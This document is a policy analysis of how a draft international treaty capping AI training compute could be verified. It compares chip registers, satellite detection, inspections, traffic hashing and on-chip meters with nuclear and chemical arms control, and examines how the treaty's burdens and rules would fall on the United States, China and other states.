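Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to move all chip clusters more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites and register them with an international body. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The state would update the register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and account for broken chips until the international body certified their destruction. Like a declaration of nuclear material, the register would not show anything a state failed to declare.

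Inspectors could close that gap for new chips by tracking production, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the special memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for advanced AI chips. But China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

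No such tracking system exists yet. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Ansari notes that these controls do not themselves include a way to check where a chip goes after it is sold.

Chips that companies have already sold are a harder problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists. Since AI chips typically last only a few years, the number unaccounted for would shrink if governments started tracking production soon.

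Satellites can find some undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single test with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower. Smaller data centres can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

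Electricity records could narrow the search for data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and inspectors would need the suspected state's utilities to hand over the records.

### How small a hidden site could break the rules

Whether inspectors need to find small sites depends on the training limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The table extends that calculation to larger clusters and to the 10²⁷ limit, assuming that linking more chips doesn't reduce efficiency.

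| Hidden cluster, in H100s | Power (megawatts) | What is visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | Chillers like those on a mid-size office | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 28 hours | 3 years |
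| 100,000 | 100 | A very large site that is hard to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |

Under the strict limit, a site too small for satellites to recognise could complete a banned run in under two weeks. Under the looser limit, anyone trying to complete a banned run quickly would need a site so large that other governments would probably notice it. A higher limit is therefore much easier to verify, though it would also permit more capable models.

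This advantage would not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about six weeks instead of three years. The drafters would then have to lower the limit to a level where satellites are of little use, or stop the methods from improving. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict research on such methods as well.

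Cheaters might also disguise a large site or spread the work over many small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Sixty unregistered sets of 16 chips would come close to the 1,000-chip row of the table if their owner could link them efficiently over the internet. Harack and colleagues choose the pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to train models this way with little loss. The draft treaty forbids networking such sets, but inspectors would still have to find them.

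### Inspectors and insiders

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would send inspectors into data centres. The draft treaty would give inspectors continuing access to every declared cluster, with cameras and instruments recording power, heat and network traffic. If the inspectors could not establish what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

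An inspector can count chips and confirm that they are off, but cannot see what a running chip computes. Restricting the cables between chips would help, because with 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster links than running one. The restriction would no longer work if developers learned to train over slow connections.

Cloud companies already record power use, network traffic and chip activity for billing and fraud detection. Ansari cites classifiers that used such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. This result applies to cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Even with an honest operator, they could raise many false alarms. If a data centre ran 10,000 jobs, 100 of them training, a classifier that was right about 95% of each kind would flag 95 training jobs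 and 495 others.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could reveal hidden sites, secret research and misuse of declared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts them among the options closest to ready, but finds their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. A state would struggle to hide a large project that needed many of them, but a few researchers looking for a better training method on ordinary computers would be much harder to catch. The draft treaty would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, but would also let the researcher's home state oversee the conversation, and few engineers would accuse their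 own government in front of its officials.

### Checking the computations

Inspectors could check what declared chips have done with a method similar to nuclear accounting. The operator would log every job, and the logged jobs would have to add up to the computing the chips could have performed, which inspectors would estimate from power use. Inspectors would then rerun a sample of the jobs to check the logs.

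A site with 10,000 H100s might perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If inspectors can estimate that total only to within 4%, the operator could hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the margin of error. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 0.4% would be enough to hide the same run. The IAEA faces the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists predicting a job's power use as an unsolved research problem.

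*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to stop operators from rewriting their logs. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Later, inspectors would choose hashes at random, and the operator would send the matching data to a secure facility, where others would rerun the computation.

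By their calculation, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. But as with visits to chemical plants, checking every operator the same number of times would favour the largest ones. If a company with a million records and a company with 100 million each falsified 1,000 of them, 3,200 checks would catch the first 96% of the time and the second 3% of the time.

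The device is only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make it hard to send a secret job's results out through the cables, but would not stop the job itself. Other researchers would also have to make the reruns reliable, because the same AI computation can produce slightly different outputs each time, and a cheater could hide information in the differences.

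The reruns would also need a place that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that rival states would build, guard and maintain together. The operator would send in the model, data and code, and the hashes would prove that these were the originals. The other side could add secret tests. Only the results would leave the centre, much as an information barrier reveals only the result of a warhead inspection. Nobody has built such a centre for a treaty. Its location would matter because the host country could seize it, along with any secrets inside, if the agreement collapsed.

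Part of the verification could be built into the chips. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which protects data during processing and lets a chip provide evidence of what code it is running. H100s also contain counters that track their operations, but these are meant for debugging, and software can access them. Researchers have proposed secure meters, including a design that would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip and take up less than 1% of an H100.

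Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty needs most, including secure meters, are the least developed. The chip-based methods would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and the new chips would take another four years to reach enough data centres. By then, chip production may be spread across more companies and so be harder to track. Ansari argues that the hardware need only show when someone has tampered with it, as the IAEA's seals do.

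Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about devices outside the chip, which they think engineers could design and install after as little as several months of focused work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious and expects that states could evade both on-chip and off-chip devices until researchers make substantial progress.

### Whom a compute threshold would cover

Nuclear safeguards fall most heavily on states that have renounced nuclear weapons, but a limit on AI training would give the United States and China the most to declare and open to inspection.

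Public figures suggest that the burden would fall very unequally on the United States and China. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 5.5%, to China. It lists another 3.36 million under other owners, some unknown, and Chinese companies may hold some of these. The analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten does not break down the remaining 15.7 million by country, but the largest buyers of AI chips are American companies. If inspectors divided 1,000 visits in proportion to chips owned, about 55 would go to owners identified as Chinese. Washington could object that American companies received most of the inspections, and Beijing could reply that those companies owned most of the chips.

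Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reliably show where inspectors would have to go. Epoch AI has located data centres holding only about 15% of the chips, and an American company may put its data centre in Ireland or Malaysia. The host country would then have to admit inspectors to check American chips, as Belgium admitted Soviet inspectors to check American missiles under the INF Treaty.

A lower threshold would spread the burden much further. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, was 10,000 to 30,000. Many of these do no AI work, but a rule that starts at 16 H100s would probably cover universities and medium-sized companies in dozens of countries.

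Staffing would also be a problem. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each nuclear power station. Doing the same at 1,000 data centres would take 2,000 people, seven times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2018. A small inspectorate would have to choose where to focus, so inspections could again be more intensive in some countries than in others, even if the treaty covered every site.

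The draft treaty would also divide inspection work unevenly. A French university planning a training run of 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. An American company would need the same two approvals, but no French inspector at either site could refuse approval.

### Exempt military and intelligence data centres

The draft treaty lets the international body vary its methods according to how sensitive a site is for national security. A military data centre might have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and they concede that the agreement could suffer if other parties saw the difference in treatment as unfair. As drafted, the treaty also requires the United States and China to agree to each challenge inspection, so either could block an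 inspection of its own sites.

The clause is milder than the national security exclusion in the American nuclear protocol, because it lightens the checks without ending them. Lighter checks would still help a cheater, because a military data centre already has the machines for a banned training run, whereas a government that wanted to make plutonium at an exempt site would have to build a plant there. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP between two weekly visits. Any state could ask for lighter checks, but only those with large military data centres would gain much.

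Supporters of the clause can argue that no great power would sign without it. That may be true today, when the available checks mostly rely on on-site inspectors. If hashes and secure reruns eventually protected an AI company's trade secrets, the case for exempting a defence ministry from inspection would be weaker.

Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment, which would remove one reason for refusing inspections. They also suggest research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could verify before the armed forces moved them to undisclosed places. Inspectors would need monitoring equipment that kept working after the move without revealing the location, and this is still only a research idea.

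### Control of the chip supply

Under the draft treaty, parties could normally buy chips from one another, but a sale of chipmaking equipment would need unanimous approval from an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China. A third country could therefore own chips under inspection but could not import the equipment for a chip factory unless both powers agreed. Scher and colleagues defend the stricter rule by noting that a factory supplies chips for many years, so a state could join, build one and then withdraw. That argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to the United States and China, each of which could veto restrictions on itself.

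A government that controls chip supplies can also punish a state without waiting for inspectors to find a violation. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, and it could delay deliveries to a country it suspected of cheating. Most countries make no advanced chips and could not retaliate in the same way.

Monitoring production would put inspectors in places that have none of the largest AI developers, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

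### Verification hardware made by one party

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. If the checks were built into the chips, China would have to trust an American company's hardware to report on Chinese data centres. It would have to worry about spying and a hidden off switch, especially since the draft treaty lists remote deactivation among the possible methods. The United States would have the same worries about chips from China's Huawei.

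Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could destroy a random sample, as Kowitt and colleagues suggest for their neutron counters, but this would probably miss a few altered chips sent to one chosen customer. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

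Their own design tries to avoid the problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. An optical splitter sends the same light down two fibres, so the operator can see every hash the inspectors receive and check that they receive nothing else. Harack and colleagues suggest making verification devices jointly in older chip factories, since most of these devices do not need the most advanced circuits.

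Even if Washington and Beijing both trusted a device, other governments would still depend on the two of them. A state without chip engineers could not check the device itself, just as a state without satellites could not count missile silos in 1972. Publishing the designs would reduce that dependence, because any government could then hire engineers to look for flaws. Governments would still need a way to confirm that the device in the data centre matched the published design.

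## Rules that would bind the leading AI states as strictly as others

A small state would struggle to check a verification device that another country built. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, it would also have no vote on how inspectors used the device. The treaty would give the main decisions to an executive council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The council would act by consensus. This presumably applies to findings that a state has broken the treaty, in which case either power could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues give the two countries this role because they think no agreement on AI would work without both.

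Drafters who wanted the United States and China to have the same duties as everyone else could borrow most of the clauses from nuclear and chemical treaties. Each of those clauses would require both countries to give something up.

### Clauses that would even out the burden

The simplest change is to base duties on a state's activities rather than its class. The draft treaty already does this. It requires every party to declare its larger chip clusters and has no equivalent of the NPT's 1967 cut-off date. The United States and China would have the most to declare.

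Rules that apply equally to every state can still preserve the leaders' advantage. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets existing models stay in use, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed that limit by mid-2025. Owners could train those models further, using up to 10²³ FLOP. A Brazilian company could therefore never lawfully train a model as large as the ones its American competitors already sell. Anyone can download many of the existing models, which reduces the unfairness, but the rest are private. To remove the advantage, the leading companies would have to share their best models or retire them, and their governments are unlikely to agree to either.

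Both powers would probably ask for a national security exemption. Drafters could refuse one, or they could require a government to explain each request in confidence to a small panel from other countries. The site would stay under ordinary checks until the panel agreed. This review would replace the "sole discretion" that Washington kept in its nuclear protocol, but foreigners would have to hear part of a secret to judge whether it deserved protection.

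A cap on total exempt compute would avoid that problem, but it would have to be very low. If a state with ten million H100s could exempt 2% of them, those 200,000 chips could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in under two hours and a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about two months. An exemption for 100 chips would be much safer, since they would need four months to reach even 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would be of little use to a modern military.

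The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) uses managed access without a right of refusal. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, a state could cover equipment and limit where inspectors went, but it would have to let them in and find some way to answer their question. The treaty should also explicitly ban domestic laws that let officials turn inspectors away, because the United States and India both passed such laws after joining the CWC. Each government could submit its implementing law for review before the treaty took effect for it. That would probably lose the treaty votes in the US Senate, which attached 28 conditions to the CWC.

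Inspection quotas could be proportional to a state's compute. Under a rule of one inspection a year for every 10,000 H100s, a state with ten million chips would receive 1,000 inspections and a state with 200,000 would receive 20. If both kept their chips in clusters of 10,000, each cluster would average one visit a year, and inspectors would be equally likely to detect a violation in either country. The draft treaty instead allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any state, however many clusters it has.

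This rule would mean about 2,000 inspections a year if applied to the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each inspection took four inspectors five days, the total would be about 40,000 person-days, roughly three times what the IAEA spent in the field in 2018. American companies would probably receive most of the visits. The rule would also give governments a reason to leave chips off their declarations, and it would send few inspectors to small clusters, which matter a lot if the training limit is low. It might therefore also need to require a minimum number of visits to each state's small sites.

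The United States and China could also inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did. The treaty might give each power 20 visits a year to the other, reserve two places on each team for inspectors drawn by lot from other countries, and send the same report to every party. The draft instead requires its technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China, while other governments see sensitive material only if the council invites them to its discussions.

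Third-state inspectors would make it harder for the two powers to agree to hide an embarrassing finding. They would also increase the number of people who might leak a secret, so both powers would want to veto individual inspectors. Recruiting them would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Most of those companies are in the two countries under inspection.

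Shared sensors would help governments that cannot afford their own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a worldwide network that collects electricity data, chip export records and patterns of cloud use. An unusual reading would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse a great power or its ally. The network would need to be very accurate. If it monitored 5,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, it would produce 600 false alarms a year, three times the number of industrial inspections the OPCW carried out in 2025.

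A leading AI state would probably resist this clause as well, because it would have to hand over electricity data that might reveal military sites. Governments could start with public information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools and rates a shared database of news, research papers and company announcements among the easiest to copy, because it needs nobody's consent. It rates compulsory lists of data centre hardware as much less feasible, because no international body has the power to demand them.

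Joint construction of the equipment has a Cold War precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In an equivalent for AI, engineers from the leading AI states, and ideally from other countries, would build a monitoring device together and try to defeat it. This might delay a treaty by years, and it would reveal some of each side's security methods to the other.

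### An inspection request at a military data centre

Suppose Brazil obtains evidence that the American military has carried out a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at a classified data centre with 10,000 H100s. The run would have taken about 28 hours. Brazil wants inspectors to investigate.

If the treaty contained a clause like the one in the US nuclear protocol, the United States might never have declared the site. If the inspectorate asked to visit anyway, the Defense Department could keep the inspectors out on national security grounds, and Brazil could not call the refusal a violation. Satellites might show a building with unusually heavy cooling, but not what its chips had computed.

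Under the CWC, the inspection would go ahead unless three quarters of the executive council voted to stop it, and the United States could not vote. But up to five days might pass between the first notice to Washington and the inspectors' entry to the site, which is long enough for the operator to finish four more banned runs or delete the records of the first.

Managed access would also work less well than it does for chemical weapons, where officials can cover secret equipment and still let inspectors test for nerve agent. In a data centre, inspectors would need to examine the same computation that officials want to keep secret. Inspectors could count the chips, read the electricity meters and interview staff, but they might still not learn whether the computation broke the rules.

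A military could prepare a site for inspection by recording hashes of its network traffic, which would later show whether anyone had altered the traffic data. If it still refused to send that data to a neutral centre for checking, it could instead connect its chips only with cables too slow for large training runs. Inspectors who had sealed the connections earlier could verify the cables without learning what the chips were doing. The military would then be unable to train its own large models, as the treaty intends.

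Under a reciprocal quota, Brazil could not request the inspection. It would have to persuade China to use one of its visits, and the site would have to be on the list of places open to inspection. China might be glad to inspect an American military data centre, and the United States would have to admit its inspectors or lose its own access to Chinese sites. But the United States would suspect that China was using Brazil's evidence as a pretext. If relations broke down, as they did between the United States and Russia in 2022, the visit might never happen.

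The table compares these rules with those in the draft treaty, under which the United States could stop the inspection by withholding its consent.

| Rule | Who can start an inspection | Can the United States lawfully prevent it? | Time to entry | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the US nuclear protocol | The inspectorate | Yes, at its sole discretion | No entry | Nobody |
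| Like the CWC | Any party | No | Up to five days after notice | All parties |
| Reciprocal quota | China | No, while the treaty is in force | Set by the treaty | The United States and China |
| Draft AI treaty | Any party, if the United States and China both agree | Yes, by withholding consent | 24 hours after approval | The executive council |

Of the rules compared here, the CWC's would bind the United States most tightly, and only they would entitle Brazil to an answer. But their five-day delay suits chemicals, which leave residues, better than it suits computers. The draft treaty's 24-hour deadline is much better for computers, and its drafters could combine it with the CWC's voting rule.

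No government has ever used the CWC's right to request a challenge inspection, which is a serious weakness of that model. Reciprocal visits took place for years because both sides wanted the information. A treaty could combine regular visits between the two powers with a right for any party to request more.

### Could the two powers be bound equally?

The hopeful argument runs as follows:

1. The United States and China each fear a secret violation by the other more than they fear inspectors at home.
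2. Inspectors can check compliance without learning important secrets.
3. The sites capable of a serious violation are few enough to inspect thoroughly.
4. Therefore both powers have good reason to accept the same strict checks.

The INF Treaty and New START are the best evidence for this argument because, under them, two hostile governments let each other inspect missiles that mattered to them. Whether the argument applies to AI depends on its premises.

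Some American critics fear Chinese cheating so much that they reject any treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They say American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore them. They add that China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They would rather the United States deny China advanced technology unilaterally and develop AI as fast as possible.

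If China is likely to cheat, that is a good reason to reject a treaty that relies on promises, but a weaker objection to one with strict inspections. If American companies would obey the rules anyway, inspectors would restrict them very little while putting pressure on Chinese companies that would otherwise break the rules. On Dodge and Hochberg's own assumptions, the United States should want inspections as intrusive as it can tolerate.

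They reply that verification against such an adversary is "almost impossible". One AI model can draft a legal document in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. They also say that computing time and model files are not open to inspection or limits. (By their own account, Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument. That has no bearing on whether it is right.)

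This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits how people use finished models. It is weaker against a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much work they have done, though too roughly to rule out a small violation. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing where chips go. They describe restricted Nvidia chips allegedly passing through Singapore under false paperwork, and at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Leaks like these would weaken export controls as well as a treaty.

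Their historical cases raise the separate problem of enforcement. They say that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. Better inspectors would not have fixed that, and the same could happen with AI if nobody were prepared to punish China or the United States. The contrast between a law-abiding America and a cheating China is also not entirely fair, because American law already lets the President refuse chemical weapons inspectors, even though refusing them would violate a treaty the United States has ratified.

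The American government also probably fears limits on itself at least as much as a Chinese violation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump told other leaders the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A government that expects to win a race has less reason to accept a limit than one that expects a draw. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead and that neither country was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to it.

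**Protecting secrets.** Engineers have started testing tools meant to prove narrow claims, such as that a group of chips is running AI models and not training them, without revealing the models or the data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot system for rerunning declared AI jobs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment and publish the results, including the failures.

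Amodo builds such tools, so it stands to gain if governments want them. A pilot on one rack with a willing operator is also a much easier test than a military data centre whose operator wants to deceive the inspectors. The premise may become true, but a government could reasonably refuse to rely on it today.

The premise that only a few sites need checking is fairly safe if the treaty restricts only the largest training runs, which need sites that are hard to hide. It is much weaker under the draft treaty's limit, which a site with 1,000 chips could reach in 12 days. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find sites of that size. Better training methods would weaken the premise further, so the two powers would have to accept checks at many more sites or let the limit become ineffective.

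Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that the United States and China could accept the same checks as each other. Neither power would have a reason to accept inspectors from Brazil or Indonesia, whose violations it fears much less than its rival's. Reciprocity could therefore produce an agreement that treats the two leaders equally but other states unequally.

### States that would follow rules they did not write

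Under the draft treaty, a country that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A country that joined would accept inspection but would have no vote on the training limit, the list of permitted methods or the choice of Director-General. The council could change all three without that country's consent. The council would be smaller than the IAEA's Board, which has 35 members, and the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41.

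The draft also allows "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, as a last resort against anyone who appears to be building superintelligence. Other parties would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. The council would review each action afterwards, so the United States or China could presumably block criticism of its own strike. Although the rule would also allow strikes on these two powers, it is hard to imagine anyone bombing an American or Chinese data centre on the basis of an inspection report, whereas a weaker state would have to take the threat seriously.

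Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond quickly, and they leave room for it to grow. They also make council members pay the organisation's regular budget, which has the real benefit of sparing poorer countries the cost of inspections. Speed is a reasonable argument for letting a few states set an emergency limit, but a poor one for leaving other governments out of decisions that will last for decades. The draft already allows the Director-General to set an emergency limit for 30 days.

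A larger council with elected members would take control of the rules away from the two powers. They might accept a compromise that let them veto changes to the training limit but not inspections or findings of non-compliance. Without some such concession, countries with ambitions in AI would have good reason to stay out of the treaty, as India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the NPT. But those three could build their own nuclear industries, and few countries could build a chip industry, so the leading AI states may be able to force an unequal treaty on others more easily than the nuclear powers could.

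### The diplomacy of 2026

On 28 July 2026 senior figures from the major AI developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Amodo, they asked the American government to support tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. These tools include the verification methods that a treaty would need, but the letter was not itself a verifiable agreement.

China made its own offers to other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July 2026 President Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Xi later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, The Daily Jagran reported. These proposals offer poorer countries a role and access to technology, which the draft treaty largely does not. As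 reported, they do not include inspections of any country, including China. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposed organisation as a way for Beijing to write the rules.

The September agreement between Washington and Beijing created a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Both say the purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither mentions limits, declarations or inspectors. The incident channel resembles the agreements under which nuclear powers notify each other of missile launches, and it relies on each side to report its own accidents.

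Four days later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. External auditing is a form of verification, but here it applies only to American companies that have agreed to it, and China gains no right to see the results.

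In November Bessent said the two governments also expected to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If American and Chinese officials used the same tests, they would find it easier to agree later on what inspectors should check. For now, each government would still test its own country's models and decide what to tell the other.

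Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to the Czech outlet Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

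TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This would be very hard even with inspectors. A commander who approves a whole campaign and one who approves each strike are both "involved", and an approval screen looks the same whether the officer thinks for ten minutes or clicks at once. Counting chips would not help, because the rule concerns how people behave inside a military command.

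In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. These controls let Washington limit Chinese computing without opening any American site to inspection in return, which makes a reciprocal treaty less urgent for the United States. They may also make such a treaty less attractive to China, which is trying to build its own chips.

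None of the agreements the two governments made in 2026 provides for verification. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the main topics. The governments could still use their new dialogue to arrange a joint trial of monitoring equipment in an ordinary commercial data centre. The trial would need no treaty and expose no military secrets, but neither government has publicly proposed one.
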